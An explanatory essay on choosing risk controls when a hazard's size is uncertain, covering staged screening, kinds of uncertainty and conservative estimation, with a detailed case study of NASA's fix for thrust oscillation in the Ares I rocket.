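# Choosing controls for hazards of uncertain size: staged screening and conservative estimates

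## The problem of choosing controls for a hazard of unknown size

Engineers and regulators often have to protect against a hazard before they know how large it is. For example, a new rocket may shake in flight, or an AI model may turn out to be able to help with an attack. The people responsible usually have to choose a protective measure early, because changes get more expensive as a design becomes more detailed. A common approach is to work in stages: assume the hazard is large, list possible measures, eliminate the weak ones, estimate the hazard more carefully, and choose from the measures that remain.

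A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a vibration, a reactor accident or a dangerous capability of an AI model. Its *magnitude* is how large it is in probability, severity or both. A *control*, or "mitigation option", is any measure that removes the hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once a control is in place. A *criterion* is a test or measure for judging controls. Some criteria are pass or fail. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a satellite that has to reach a certain orbit, where a launcher that cannot lift it there is ruled out, whatever its other merits. Other criteria, such as cost, are matters of degree.

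*Risk Treatment*, a reference page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, quotes a wider list of responses from an information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27000:2014. Besides removing the source of a risk or changing its likelihood or consequences, the list includes calling off the activity, sharing the risk with another party, and keeping the risk "by informed choice". The last option allows for doing nothing, which is the right choice when the hazard is small enough.

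### Why the right control depends on magnitude

Suppose a workshop has solvent vapour in the air, measured on a scale where 1 is the highest safe concentration. The owner can leave the air as it is, install an extraction fan that removes 90 per cent of the vapour, or enclose the whole process in a sealed line that removes 99.9 per cent but costs fifty times as much as the fan.

If the air holds 5, the fan brings it down to 0.5 and she needs nothing more. At 50, the same fan leaves 5, which is five times the safe level, and only the sealed line is enough. At 0.5, she needs no control at all. If her best guess is 5, an error of a quarter would not matter, since the fan is the right choice at both 4 and 6, but if she could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, she cannot tell which of the three courses to take.

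Errors of that size happen even in organisations with many analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000 before the Challenger accident, and a study for the agency put it at 1 in 78 flights just after.

A control that is too weak leaves workers breathing unsafe air, and they may take fewer precautions than before because they can hear a fan running. If the control is too strong, it costs money that could have been spent on another hazard, and it often takes extra time and reduces performance.

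The control can also introduce a hazard. A sealed line keeps vapour in, and if the solvent is flammable, the line may hold an explosive mixture that would have dispersed in an open room. The standard that Fraunhofer quotes includes a warning that treatment "can create new risks or modify existing risks", and Dezfuli and colleagues want teams to discuss any significant new risk as soon as they list an option. Assuming the worst is therefore not automatically safe. If the workshop air was already at only 0.5, the owner who seals the line has removed a harmless smell and created a possible explosion hazard. Residual risk has to include any risk the control adds.

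### Variability and lack of knowledge

People who say they do not know the size of a hazard may mean one of two things, and whether more research will help them depends on which they mean.

More data can help us describe natural variability better, but can't reduce it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Uncertainty and Variability* uses body weight as an example. Weighing everyone in a town would give us a very good measure of the average and spread, but wouldn't change anyone's weight.

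The other is lack of knowledge. A family that has never tested its tap water does not know how much lead is in it, and one laboratory test would remove most of that ignorance. More generally, EPA notes that an assessor can assume the concentration of a chemical in the environment or measure it, and that measuring leaves less uncertainty.

Real hazards nearly always involve both uncertainty and variability. How much lead a person swallows depends on the concentration in the water and on how much water the person drinks, which EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) gives as an example of variability. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, find both uncertainty and variability at every step from the spraying of a pesticide to its effect on health. Nobody may know exactly how much pesticide a farmer released, and some of it may turn into something more or less toxic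 before it reaches anyone.

Risk analysts call variability *aleatory* uncertainty and lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. Dezfuli and colleagues illustrate both with spacecraft parts. An engineer who knew the average failure rate of every component still could not say which one, if any, would fail on the next flight, and this uncertainty is aleatory. If a component is new and nobody has tested it to failure, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because the engineer does not know its average failure rate.

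NASA (2011), in the first edition of the same handbook, gives an example that combines them. A component has to work for 17 years on a planetary mission, but engineers have tested it for only one. It might fail early by chance even if its average failure rate were known exactly, and one year of testing leaves that rate uncertain. More testing would reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but the engineers would have to change the design to reduce the risk of early failure by chance.

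Waiting for a better estimate may help someone choose a control when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. When it comes from variability, waiting yields little more than a better description of the spread, and the control has to cope with all of it. Dezfuli and colleagues do not always separate the two when they rank alternative designs, but they say that doing so "can be essential" when a team is considering mitigation options.

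Sometimes a quantity varies so little that the variation can be ignored. EPA has assumed by default that every adult weighs 70 kilograms, which is correct within 25 per cent for most adults. Where the variation is wide, an assessor may use the highest value instead of the average, as long as the report states that the estimate rests on an extreme case.

### The stages in order

The table lists the stages of the method, what the people working on each stage need, and what they pass to the next. NASA followed a similar sequence when it looked for a way to deal with vibration in the Ares I rocket.

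| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Make a conservative first estimate | Existing data, rough models, experience with similar systems | A deliberately high figure for the hazard, with its assumptions |
| List controls | The high figure, the objectives and the criteria | A broad list, with a short description of each control and its side effects |
| Screen | The list and some cheap tests | A shortlist, and a record of every discard with the reason for it |
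| Refine the estimate | The shortlist, new measurements, better models | A narrower range for the hazard |
| Compare the shortlist | The refined range and a closer study of each remaining control | Residual risk, cost and design impact for each control |
| Choose | The comparison and the judgement of whoever is accountable | A control, the reasons for it and an accepted residual risk |
| Revisit | Operating experience and new evidence | A confirmed choice, or a return to an earlier stage |

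Analysts have to define the criteria for choosing a control before they list the alternatives. NASA uses this order in its guidance on decision analysis, probably because people who already favour one control will find criteria to suit it.

A *conservative estimate* is one that analysts deliberately choose to make an unsafe decision less likely. A conservative estimate of a hazard's size is therefore high. Such an estimate can also save work. EPA describes a tiered approach in which assessors begin with a simple assessment and use it to decide whether to look further. They can stop if even a deliberately high estimate is below the safe level.

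A risk estimate that is meant to be high may not be, because analysts usually build it by adding up the accident scenarios they have thought of, which leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Dezfuli and colleagues call a picture of risk based only on identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative". They propose adding a margin based on the record of similar activities. In their hypothetical example, the known risks give a 1 per cent chance of losing a crew. For that type of project (new technology, built under time pressure), the total risk has historically been five times the known part, so the estimate becomes 5 per cent. The size of the margin is a rough judgement, but leaving it out means assuming that unidentified scenarios add no risk.

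Dezfuli and colleagues say the list of controls should be "conservatively broad". It should allow expensive controls that would avoid a significant risk, and unusual ones that depart from a technical standard but achieve its purpose by other means, but it should exclude purely speculative ones.

*Screening* means using simple tests to remove options before anyone studies the rest in detail. At this stage the same authors accept discarding a control only if it cannot meet a fixed requirement or if another control beats it on every measure. Because the figures are still rough, the team keeps doubtful controls, to "err on the side of inclusion". Risk analysts may drop a control on their own only when it is clearly infeasible. Discarding a control for any other reason involves a judgement about what matters, so the people who will answer for the decision must be involved.

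Refinement comes after screening because good estimates take a lot of work, and a team with a shortlist knows which questions are worth that work. Suppose the workshop owner knows the vapour level is between 2 and 8. The fan is the right choice anywhere in that range, so another measurement would not change her decision. If the range is 5 to 20, she should probably measure again, because the fan is too weak above 10.

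One option can be clearly better than another even when the performance of both is very uncertain. Dezfuli and colleagues give the example of two designs that are identical except for one small improvement. Their ranges of possible performance may overlap almost completely, but the improved design is better in every case, because whatever makes one estimate wrong makes the other wrong by the same amount. Similarly, we may not know how much vapour either of two fans would leave in the same room, but we know the stronger one would leave less.

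Whoever chooses a control also accepts the residual risk, and should record why. When several controls are adequate, engineers often prefer the one with the least *design impact*, meaning the one that changes the system least. Comparing controls requires people to agree on at least a rough range for the hazard's size. They cannot do this under deep uncertainty, where they agree on neither a model nor a set of probabilities.

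ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management (ISO, 2018), emphasises that new experience, knowledge and analysis can lead people to revise their actions and controls at every stage. The last row of the table is therefore a little misleading if it suggests that revisiting happens only once, at the end. A year without illness in the workshop is welcome, but it is weak evidence about a harm that may take ten years to appear.

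### Two errors in screening

A team that screens controls can discard the best one, or spend weeks studying controls that had no chance of being chosen. Stricter tests reduce the wasted effort but make it more likely that the team discards the best control. Dezfuli and colleagues give no formula for balancing these risks and call the work an art that benefits from experience.

NASA gives an example of how a well-placed test can save work. Suppose a lunar mission assembles its spacecraft in Earth orbit, so the part launched first has to wait for the rest. Planners can allow for a short wait or a long one, and each choice leads to many possible designs. Propellant boils away during a long wait, so the mission needs more propellant, bigger tanks and a launcher that can lift them. If a calculation of the boil-off shows that this penalty is prohibitive, the planners can drop every long-wait design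 without studying any of them closely.

The same shortcut can lead a team to discard the wrong controls. A team that drops a control after testing it on one or two measures assumes that its performance on the others could not make up for the poor result. NASA warns that this assumption may be false, and that a team can lose an option that is attractive overall because it did badly in one area. NASA advises going back to the discarded options once there is a preferred one, to check that the preferred option is better.

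Teams are likely to neglect that check because one error is easier to see than the other. Wasted study shows up in the budget, but when a team discards a control that would have worked, nobody builds it and nobody finds out. A team that hears complaints only about wasted hours will tend to screen too strictly.

The cautious first estimate adds to the problem. Suppose the true vapour level in the workshop is 5, but the owner starts from 50 to be careful. At 50, the fan would leave five times the safe level, so she reasonably rejects it. Later measurements bring the estimate down to 5, but by then the only control on her shortlist is the sealed line, which is fifty times the price and carries a risk of explosion. Her caution about the hazard led her to reject the lighter control, although caution at the screening stage was supposed to mean keeping options on the list.

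So a large fall in the estimate is by itself a reason to reopen the list. Reviewing it takes little time if the owner recorded why she dropped each control. Controls that cost too much or did not fit the building will still fail for the same reason, so she only has to reconsider those she dropped as too weak, which here means the fan.

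## How NASA chose a fix for vibration in the Ares I rocket

Ares I was a rocket that NASA designed to replace the space shuttle. It was meant to carry astronauts into orbit in a capsule called Orion, as part of Constellation, a programme to return people to the Moon. In October 2007, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center became concerned that the rocket would shake dangerously during launch. SpaceNews reported that their simulations suggested the vibration might break the rocket apart. NASA chose a fix in December 2009, but for most of those two years it had no data from test firings of the new motor.

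### Why a solid rocket shakes

The first stage of Ares I was a solid rocket motor, a long tube of rubbery propellant that burns from the inside out. As hot gas flows past breaks in the propellant, it forms swirls that can set up a pressure wave travelling up and down the motor. Engineers call this effect *thrust oscillation*. Longer motors resonate at lower frequencies. The shuttle's four-segment boosters resonated at about 15 hertz (cycles per second), while the five-segment Ares I motor would resonate at about 12. NASA later refined the prediction to 12.3 hertz, according to *Constellation Finalizes Thrust Oscillation Fix*, a collection of three of the programme's posts from 2009.

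Garry Lyles, who led NASA's team on the problem, told FlightGlobal that the pressure pulses are only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the motor's maximum pressure. But they can build up into larger vibrations, as well-timed pushes do on a swing, if they come at close to one of the rocket's natural frequencies, at which it stretches and shortens most easily. In early 2008 NASA calculated that one of these frequencies was 11.7 hertz, very close to the motor's 12 hertz.

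A structure shakes more when the frequency of the pushes on it is close to its natural frequency. Let *r* be the frequency of the pushes divided by the natural frequency, and let ζ be the damping, which measures how quickly the structure absorbs energy. According to a textbook formula, the structure moves 1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²) times as far as it would under a constant push of the same strength. With damping of 0.01 (an assumed value, for illustration), pushes at 12 hertz move a structure about 18 times as far if its natural frequency is 11.7 hertz, and about 5 times as far if it is 11 hertz. NASA wanted the two frequencies to be at least 1 hertz apart.

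The same formula suggests why the early estimates were so uncertain. If the rocket's natural frequency were really 11.4 hertz, the factor would be about 9, so an error of less than 3 per cent in one input would have doubled the predicted shaking. A real rocket is far more complicated than the formula assumes, but it is just as sensitive near resonance.

### The shortlist of April 2008

The estimate began to fall almost at once. Lyles's team went through the analysis to remove "overconservatism", and by spring 2008 NASA saw little or no risk to the rocket's structure, according to FlightGlobal. The danger to the crew remained. Lyles said that further analysis might show that the two frequencies were far enough apart, but that NASA could not count on it. His team therefore looked for controls while other engineers prepared to put sensors on shuttle boosters.

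NASA managers said that August that, without a fix, the crew would feel vibration of 5 to 6 g for a few seconds, about 115 seconds into the flight. (One g is the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface.) The limit for keeping astronauts able to read, speak and work switches was 0.25 g, which NASA had inherited from the Gemini flights of the 1960s. Bergin's *Thrust Oscillation options outlined for Ares I PDR* put a separate limit, meant to protect their health, at 3.7 g. Getting from 6 g to below 3.7 g takes a reduction of less than half, but getting to 0.25 g takes a 24-fold reduction, so nearly all the difficulty came from the need to keep the crew able to work.

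NASA had shortlisted three controls by April 2008, Chris Bergin reported in *Ares I Thrust Oscillation mitigation options head into trade study*. Bergin wrote for the news site NASASpaceflight.com and worked from internal NASA documents. Much of what outsiders know about the options NASA dropped comes from him, since NASA's own posts mostly describe the ones it kept.

| Control | Expected effect | Payload penalty | Main drawbacks |
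|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed thrusters at the base of the rocket, firing against the oscillation | About a tenfold reduction | About 500 lb (230 kg) | Thrust in the wrong direction; new ways to fail; harsh conditions at the base |
| Isolation mounts between the first and second stages | Within the health limit, but not the performance limit | Up to 1,000 lb (450 kg) | A more flexible joint; new ways to fail |
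| Tuned mass absorber, using the first stage's parachutes as a weight on springs | Twofold if passive, threefold if powered | Less than the other two | Immature design; harder recovery of the first stage; new ways to fail |

None of the three controls was enough alone. If the starting point was 6 g, even the thrusters would leave 0.6 g, more than twice the limit, though the April documents may have used a different starting figure. NASA kept all three and looked for combinations. Requiring each control to meet the limit by itself would have ruled them all out.

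Bergin expected NASA to reject the isolation mounts first, because they would add flexibility to a joint whose strength was already in doubt. The absorber was the favourite because it reused weight the rocket already carried, and weight on a first stage reduces payload relatively little, since the stage drops away after about two minutes. SpaceNews reported that NASA, at a briefing that month, put the penalty for absorbers at only 45 to 90 kg. Small savings mattered because, according to documents Bergin saw, the second stage weighed 31,526 lb against an allocation of 30,800 lb before anyone had added a fix for vibration.

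### Plans A and B

Bergin's *Thrust Oscillation* reports that in July engineers favoured either the pulsed thrusters or the parachute-based absorber, probably with isolators under the crew's seats. The thruster concept had grown to eight engines, four firing up and four firing down, to counter an oscillating force of about 38,000 lb. One worry was that supersonic air might tear the engines off during the ascent. NASA still gave the vibration problem its highest risk rating. An internal note of 10 July explained that the team's plan could not lower the rating because the work so far was "research, not mitigation". That description fits the refining of an estimate, which can show that a hazard is smaller than people feared but doesn't reduce the vibration itself.

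In August, NASA ruled out fixes that would change the rocket's configuration, including a four-segment first stage and any change to how the propellant burned inside the motor. Both would have acted on the source of the vibration instead of cushioning the crew from it, and a four-segment motor, being shorter, would have raised the vibration's frequency back towards 15 hertz. Both options would also have forced engineers to redo much of the design, which is probably why NASA excluded them. Lyles had said in the spring that NASA could alter the motor's internal flow, but only later in the programme.

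The controls that remained went into two plans, which Bergin described from the documents:

- Plan A had isolators between the stages, passive absorbers around the base of the rocket, and isolators under the crew's seats. The seat isolators weighed 500 lb and would bring the last 1 g down to 0.25 g, but their design was immature.
- Plan B1 used the pulsed thrusters, which needed more than four years of development.
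- Plan B2 had isolators between the stages and battery-powered absorbers at the base, with no change to the seats.
- Plan B3 was B2 with a second ring of isolators between the second stage and Orion.

NASA's managers told reporters about a combination that matched B2. *Shock Absorber Plan Set for NASA's New Rocket* (Malik, 2008) reports that they expected the isolators to cut the vibration from 6 g to about 1 g, and 16 absorbers to cut it further to 0.25 g. This was exactly the 24-fold reduction that the limit required, so the plan had little margin if either part underperformed.

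The estimated loss of payload had also grown. Scientific American's *How NASA plans to quell Ares 1 rocket vibrations* put it at 1,200 to 1,400 lb (about 540 to 640 kg), whereas the April estimate for absorbers alone had been 45 to 90 kg. Managers said 8,000 lb of spare capacity would cover the loss, but a team that had compared options using the April figures would have underestimated the design impact by a factor of at least six.

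Four months later, Bergin (2008) reported in *Ares I Thrust Oscillation meetings conclude with encouraging data, changes* that the problem had fallen from the programme's top three risks to 35th. The team now recommended passive absorbers, which weigh less than powered ones, although some engineers at Marshall still wanted the powered version.

The new ranking was based on two analyses. Analysts had concluded that the crew would need to act manually during those few seconds only if they had to abort the flight after the computers had failed to do so. They put the risk of this at 1 in 150,000. Computer simulations also suggested that the oscillation would affect Orion on only one flight in three, though critics took this result as a sign that the simulations were inaccurate.

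The 1 in 150,000 figure is low because the crew would rarely need to read a display at that moment, so it is a poor measure of how hard the rocket would shake. NASA's estimate of the risk had fallen, but the motor and the limit had not changed, and nobody had yet fired the development motor for Ares I.

### A wider list in 2009

In spring 2009 NASA described two main options. One was a ring of 136 C-shaped steel springs between the stages, based on a device that had protected 17 spacecraft from launch vibration. The other was the set of passive absorbers at the base. NASA paused work on the powered absorbers but kept the option of restarting it.

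NASA was also studying two alternatives in case the main options fell short. One was the "dual plane" design, with one ring of springs between the stages and another below Orion, as in Plan B3. The other was a new proposal for a device inside the second stage's liquid oxygen (LOX) tank that would move the liquid against the vibration. This *LOX damper* works like a mass absorber, but the moving weight is propellant the rocket has to carry anyway. SpaceNews reported that the Orion project also asked a separate NASA engineering centre to design a way to absorb vibration at the cockpit.

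Over the following months, sensors on three shuttle flights provided better data on how pressure oscillations behave in real boosters, and some flights also had sensors on the crew seats. NASA's engineers ran each simulation with more than 10,000 combinations of motor force, structural response and pattern of vibration. They wanted to move the frequencies 1.5 to 2 hertz apart and to be 99 per cent certain of avoiding a problem.

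The dual-plane design had been too heavy to include. Replacing the steel in its springs with titanium reduced the weight and improved performance, and by the middle of the year the design was outperforming the other passive systems. It was still available because NASA had never removed it from the list.

### The limit and the estimate both change

Meanwhile, NASA was testing whether the old limit of 0.25 g was right. For *Effects of Transverse Seat Vibration on Near-Viewing Readability of Alphanumeric Symbology* (2009), Adelstein, Beutter and colleagues shook 16 people in a reclining chair at 12 hertz while they read short strings of letters or numbers from a display like Orion's. At 0.3 g they read as well as when the chair was still. With small type, they were slower and made more mistakes at 0.5 g. At 0.7 g they took about 50 per cent longer and got about 30 per cent of answers wrong,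 against 5 per cent without vibration. With larger type, they did worse only at 0.7 g. The effects ended as soon as the vibration stopped.

NASA then proposed a new limit in two parts. Vibration could peak at 0.7 g, but its root-mean-square average over any five seconds could not exceed 0.21 g. For a steady vibration, the root mean square is the peak divided by √2, so an average of 0.21 g corresponds to a peak of about 0.3 g. That is probably not a coincidence, since 0.3 g is the highest level at which Adelstein and colleagues found no loss of reading. The peak limit nearly tripled, but the limit on sustained vibration rose by only about a fifth.

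Allowing short peaks of 0.7 g is harder to justify from the reading test. Adelstein and colleagues warned that the final limit might have to be lower than their results suggested, because they had not tested decisions, hand controls or the full suit and helmet. Their volunteers also lay in normal gravity. According to the abstract of *Influence of Combined Whole-Body Vibration Plus G-Loading on Visual Performance*, the oscillation on Ares I would come when acceleration was highest, in roughly the last 20 seconds before the first stage separated.

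The estimate of the hazard changed because of a ground test. On 10 September 2009, NASA and its contractor ATK fired the first five-segment development motor, DM-1, in Utah. SpaceNews (2009) reported that Dale Thomas, Constellation's deputy manager, told a conference that "the motor was very quiet", with an oscillating force two to three times lower than predicted.

If the vibration reaching the crew fell in proportion to the force in the motor, the 2008 estimate of 6 g would drop to 2 to 3 g. Under the old limit, NASA's controls would then have had to reduce vibration 8- to 12-fold instead of 24-fold. Under the new peak limit, they would have had to reduce it about ninefold at 6 g, but only three- or fourfold at the lower estimate. For sustained vibration, the new limit helps much less, and nearly all the decrease in the required reduction comes from the lower motor force.

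Either change would have made a weaker control look adequate, but the evidence for them is different. The motor test measured the hazard, while the new limit was a judgement about how much shaking an astronaut can work through. Low vibration in the test is not evidence for that judgement. Readers told only that the vibration problem had become manageable cannot tell how much each change contributed.

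### The choice in December 2009

A few days before the motor test, NASA's managers had decided to pursue the dual-plane springs. Thomas said the springs would deal with about 98 per cent of the problem the models predicted. If the LOX damper worked, he added, NASA could probably drop the springs below Orion and use a single ring, which would cost about a third less.

The next test, Ares I-X, flew on 28 October and also looked reassuring. Mission manager Bob Ess said the oscillations seemed very small and similar to the shuttle's, according to Universe Today's *Ares I-X Manager Addresses Booster Damage, Stage Tumbling and Thrust Oscillation*.

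On 17 December the programme's control board chose the LOX damper and the upper ring of springs, the one below Orion, which Thomas had expected to leave out. NASA did not explain the switch in its announcement.

| Control | April 2008 | August 2008 | Spring 2009 | December 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed thrusters | Shortlist | Plan B1 | No longer among NASA's options | Out |
| Mass absorbers in the first stage | Shortlist (favourite) | Plans A, B2 and B3 | Main option | Out |
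| Springs between the stages | Shortlist (doubtful) | Plans A, B2 and B3 | Main option | Out |
| Springs below Orion | Absent | Plan B3 | Alternative | Chosen |
| LOX damper | Absent | Absent | Alternative | Chosen |

Neither of the controls NASA chose was on its April 2008 shortlist of three. The springs were a version of a shortlisted idea, made of a lighter metal and put in a different place, and the damper came later. NASA arrived at them because it continued to add candidates after the first screening and kept weak ones as alternatives. If it had stopped adding candidates in April 2008 and compared those three more precisely, it would have chosen something else.

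NASA added hardware even though, by December, neither the ground test nor the flight had shown a problematic oscillation. Jeff Hanley, who managed Constellation, acknowledged that his team had "assumed the worst" at the start. He argued that the two controls would add confidence as the design matured, and that settling the matter would keep the program on schedule and let contractors know what to build.

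NASA said that the team would "scar" the second stage, which means preparing the structure so that workers can fit the hardware later "if desirable". The announcement is ambiguous, because NASA also said that the updated design would include the springs and the damper. Scarring requires some brackets and reserved space, which add weight and work, but it lets a programme postpone the larger commitment. This is useful when an estimate is falling but people don't yet trust it, as long as there is still time to install the hardware if the estimate goes back up.

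### A fix that never flew

On 1 February 2010, less than seven weeks after the decision, President Obama announced that he intended to cancel Constellation. The programme ended, NASA kept Orion for later missions, and the complete Ares I never flew.

Later tests supported the lower estimate. According to SpaceNews, NASA and ATK concluded after a second ground firing in 2010 that oscillation in five-segment motors was 30 to 60 per cent less than they had once predicted. Thomas had reported a larger difference after the first firing.

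The Ares I-X test flight is weaker evidence about Ares I than its name suggests. *Ares I-X Flight Data Evaluation* (Huebner, Waits and colleagues, 2011) describes a vehicle with a four-segment shuttle motor, a dummy fifth segment, and a simulator in place of the second stage. The flight therefore tested neither the 12-hertz motor nor the real structure above it. NASA's *Ares I-X Flight Test Results* (2010) reported oscillation "significantly lower than predicted", while Huebner and colleagues concluded that the flight had validated the prediction methods. Both can be true if the methods were sound and the inputs cautious. But a model that overpredicts vibration in one vehicle may not do so in another.

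NASA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they could not verify a fix until thrust oscillation occurred during a flight of the integrated Ares I. They did not expect it on every flight, so they could not say when they could verify a fix (GAO, *Constellation Program Cost and Schedule Will Remain Uncertain*, 2009).

If the disputed figure of one flight in three was right, a single test flight had a two-in-three chance of showing no oscillation, whether or not the fix worked. NASA would have needed eight flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the oscillation at least once. GAO reported that NASA at one stage planned only one integrated test flight before putting a crew on board.

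Nobody knows, then, whether the springs and the damper would have protected a crew, or whether the crew would have needed them. The quiet motor makes it more likely that a lighter fix, or perhaps no fix, would have been enough. The case also can't show that working in stages led NASA to a better design than changing the motor in 2008 would have, because NASA never developed that alternative far enough to compare.

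## Conservative estimates and how they are refined

NASA began its work on the Ares I vibration by assuming the worst. Other common ways to make an estimate conservative are to take a high percentile, apply a safety factor, or use cautious default values. With some of these methods, a reader can work out how much caution the estimate contains, which matters when somebody later wants to lower the estimate.

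### Four ways to be cautious

In a *worst-case* estimate, analysts set every unknown to its most harmful value. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how EPA estimated the greatest risk that air pollution posed to any individual. The agency imagined someone who spends their whole life at the point of highest pollution, never leaving even to go to school or indoors. Nobody can say how unlikely such a case is. The estimate may be close to the truth if a family lives beside the factory fence, and far too high if the nearest house is half a mile upwind.

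A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of cases fall. In EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), the "high end" of a range starts at the 90th percentile. A high percentile is less arbitrary than a worst case because it has a stated chance of being too low. But readers need to know whether the percentile describes differences between people or the analyst's uncertainty.

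In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), the risk analyst Adam Finkel gives the example of a test in which 2 of 50 rodents develop tumours. The best estimate of the risk is 4 per cent, but the true risk could be 10 per cent, with the low count due to chance. To allow for this, EPA used a 95 per cent upper limit on the risk in its calculations. That limit does not account for people who are more sensitive to the chemical than most.

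A *safety factor* is a fixed multiplier. An engineer who expects a floor to carry two tonnes may design it to carry four. Finkel points out that engineers use such margins partly to protect against kinds of failure that nobody has identified. The fivefold adjustment in NASA's risk handbook serves the same purpose. A safety factor is quick to apply, but it usually has no probability attached, so people can't easily tell whether a factor of two is generous or barely adequate.

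A *cautious default* is a standard assumption that assessors use when they have no data, such as that everyone drinks two litres of tap water a day. Defaults save work and keep assessors from reaching different answers just because one is more cautious than another. But some defaults are far from realistic. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, EPA assumed that factories would use new dyes for 40 years, when the average dye lasted less than a third of that time.

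Some defaults also settle large scientific disputes without much discussion. To apply a mouse experiment to people, assessors scale up the dose by either body weight or surface area. Using surface area makes the estimated human risk about 13 times higher. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the evidence gave little reason to prefer either method, and EPA chose surface area.

### Tiered assessment

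Regulators have far more chemicals to consider than they can study closely. Canada's list alone has 23,000 substances, according to EPA's guidance page *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types* (updated January 2026). Regulators therefore work in tiers, and only chemicals that fail a cautious first assessment get a more detailed one. The first assessment uses existing data, a simple equation and a single value for each input.

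EPA's simplest formula for the amount of a chemical a person inhales multiplies its concentration in the air by the person's breathing rate. Suppose a factory emits two solvents, and the highest safe intake of each is 100 micrograms a day. The assessor assumes a neighbour stands at the factory fence all day and breathes 20 cubic metres of air. If the air there holds 2 micrograms of the first solvent per cubic metre, the neighbour inhales 40 micrograms, and the assessor can stop assessing it. If it holds 20 micrograms of the second solvent per cubic metre, the neighbour inhales 400, which is four times the limit.

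Nobody lives at the fence, so this doesn't show that anyone is in danger. The next step is to measure the air at the nearest house. If that air holds 4 micrograms of the second solvent, the intake falls to 80, and the second solvent passes too.

Other refinements include better models of how a chemical spreads and, in the most detailed assessments, *probabilistic* methods. These replace each single input value with a distribution of possible values, so the result is also a distribution. To decide what to refine first, assessors can vary the inputs one at a time to see which most affects the estimate. After each round, EPA wants them to check whether the estimate is good enough for its purpose. They continue until it is, or until they run out of data, time or money.

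The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a first-tier method for assessing the combined non-cancer harms of several chemicals. Assessors divide the exposure to each chemical by its safe level and add the results to get a *hazard index*. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA report human risk assessment for combined exposure*, a total below 1 is of low concern, and a total above 1 means that assessors should refine the estimate or that somebody should manage the risk. The factory's two solvents would score 0.4 and 0.8, which are each below 1 but add up to 1.2. The cheapest next step would be to measure the first solvent at the house as well, because its score is still based on the exposure of a neighbour at the fence.

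Adding separate risks to estimate their combined effect is itself an assumption, and the result can be too low. Finkel reports that the cancer rate among asbestos workers who had smoked was more than three times the rate expected from adding the separate risks of asbestos and smoking.

A tiered system protects well against false alarms but poorly against false reassurance. If the first estimate is too high, the hazard gets a second look. If it is too low, the hazard passes and nobody discovers the error, just as a team that discards a good control never learns that it was good. An agency could check for these errors by doing the expensive assessment on a random sample of the hazards that passed, though this would use up some of the money that tiering is supposed to save.

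### The safe direction depends on the question

When deciding whether a hazard can be dismissed, analysts should estimate it on the high side. For example, if a workshop owner's highest plausible estimate of solvent vapour is 80% of the safe limit, she doesn't need to add controls for the vapour.

To show that a control is enough, she should overstate the hazard and understate the control. At her best guess of 5, the fan would leave 0.5. But if the level could be 8, and a clogged filter could cut the fan's performance from 90 to 80 per cent, the fan would leave 1.6, so she cannot yet call it sufficient. If she assumed a level of 8 but kept the fan maker's figure of 90 per cent, she would get 0.8 and wrongly think she had allowed for everything.

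When analysts are deciding whether to discard a control as too weak or not worth its price, the cautious approach is instead to overstate how well it works. In nuclear licensing, for example, analysts first assume that a control would remove all of the risk.

Neither an overestimate nor an underestimate of harm is safe for ranking controls. Suppose an assessor counts each unit of vapour left in the air as $20,000 of harm. A fan costs $1,000, and a sealed line that removes 99.9 per cent of the vapour costs $50,000.

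| Vapour level | Fan: price plus remaining harm | Sealed line: price plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $11,000 | $50,100 |
| 50 | $101,000 | $51,000 |

The ranking of the two controls reverses at a level of about 25. If she uses 50 to be careful when the true level is 5, she chooses the line and is about $39,000 worse off. Using 5 when the true level is 50 leads her to choose the fan, which leaves her $50,000 worse off. Overstating the hazard favours strong and costly controls because it exaggerates the value of the last few per cent they remove. Understating how well both controls work has the same effect, because assuming that each lets through twice as much vapour as it really does is equivalent to assuming twice as much vapour in the room. She would do better to rank the controls on a realistic estimate and then check whether the order changes within the plausible range.

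Estimates of what controls cost can also be too high, which favours weak controls. In 1974, an industry study claimed that a proposed US limit on vinyl chloride in workplaces would force plastics makers to raise prices by about 80 per cent or shut down. By April 1975 the main producers expected a rise of about 5 per cent, according to Finkel. He offers this as a striking example and says nobody had compared predicted and actual costs in detail.

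### How caution compounds

Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities. Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate?* gives a formula with six, including the size of the population and how much of the chemical people absorb. If an analyst is a little cautious about each quantity, the result can be very cautious. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, so the final estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

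Percentiles compound in a less obvious way. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors: a chemical's concentration, its potency, and the amount people take in. Each factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in its natural logarithm, so about two-thirds of its values lie between 0.37 and 2.7.

The 95th percentile of each of the three factors is e^1.645, or about 5.2. An assessor who multiplies these percentiles gets about 139. But the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, because the variances of independent quantities add. The true 95th percentile of the product is therefore e^(1.645 × 1.73), or about 17. The assessor's figure is about eight times as high and lies at roughly the 99.8th percentile.

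Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three independent factors gives such an extreme result because the factors are rarely all high at once. With two factors, the same method gives the 99th percentile of the product, and with five it gives about the 99.99th. An assessor who wants the 95th percentile of a product of three such factors could set each at about its 83rd percentile. A more general solution is to have a computer draw random values for the factors thousands of times, multiply each set, and find the result that exceeds 95 per cent of the others.

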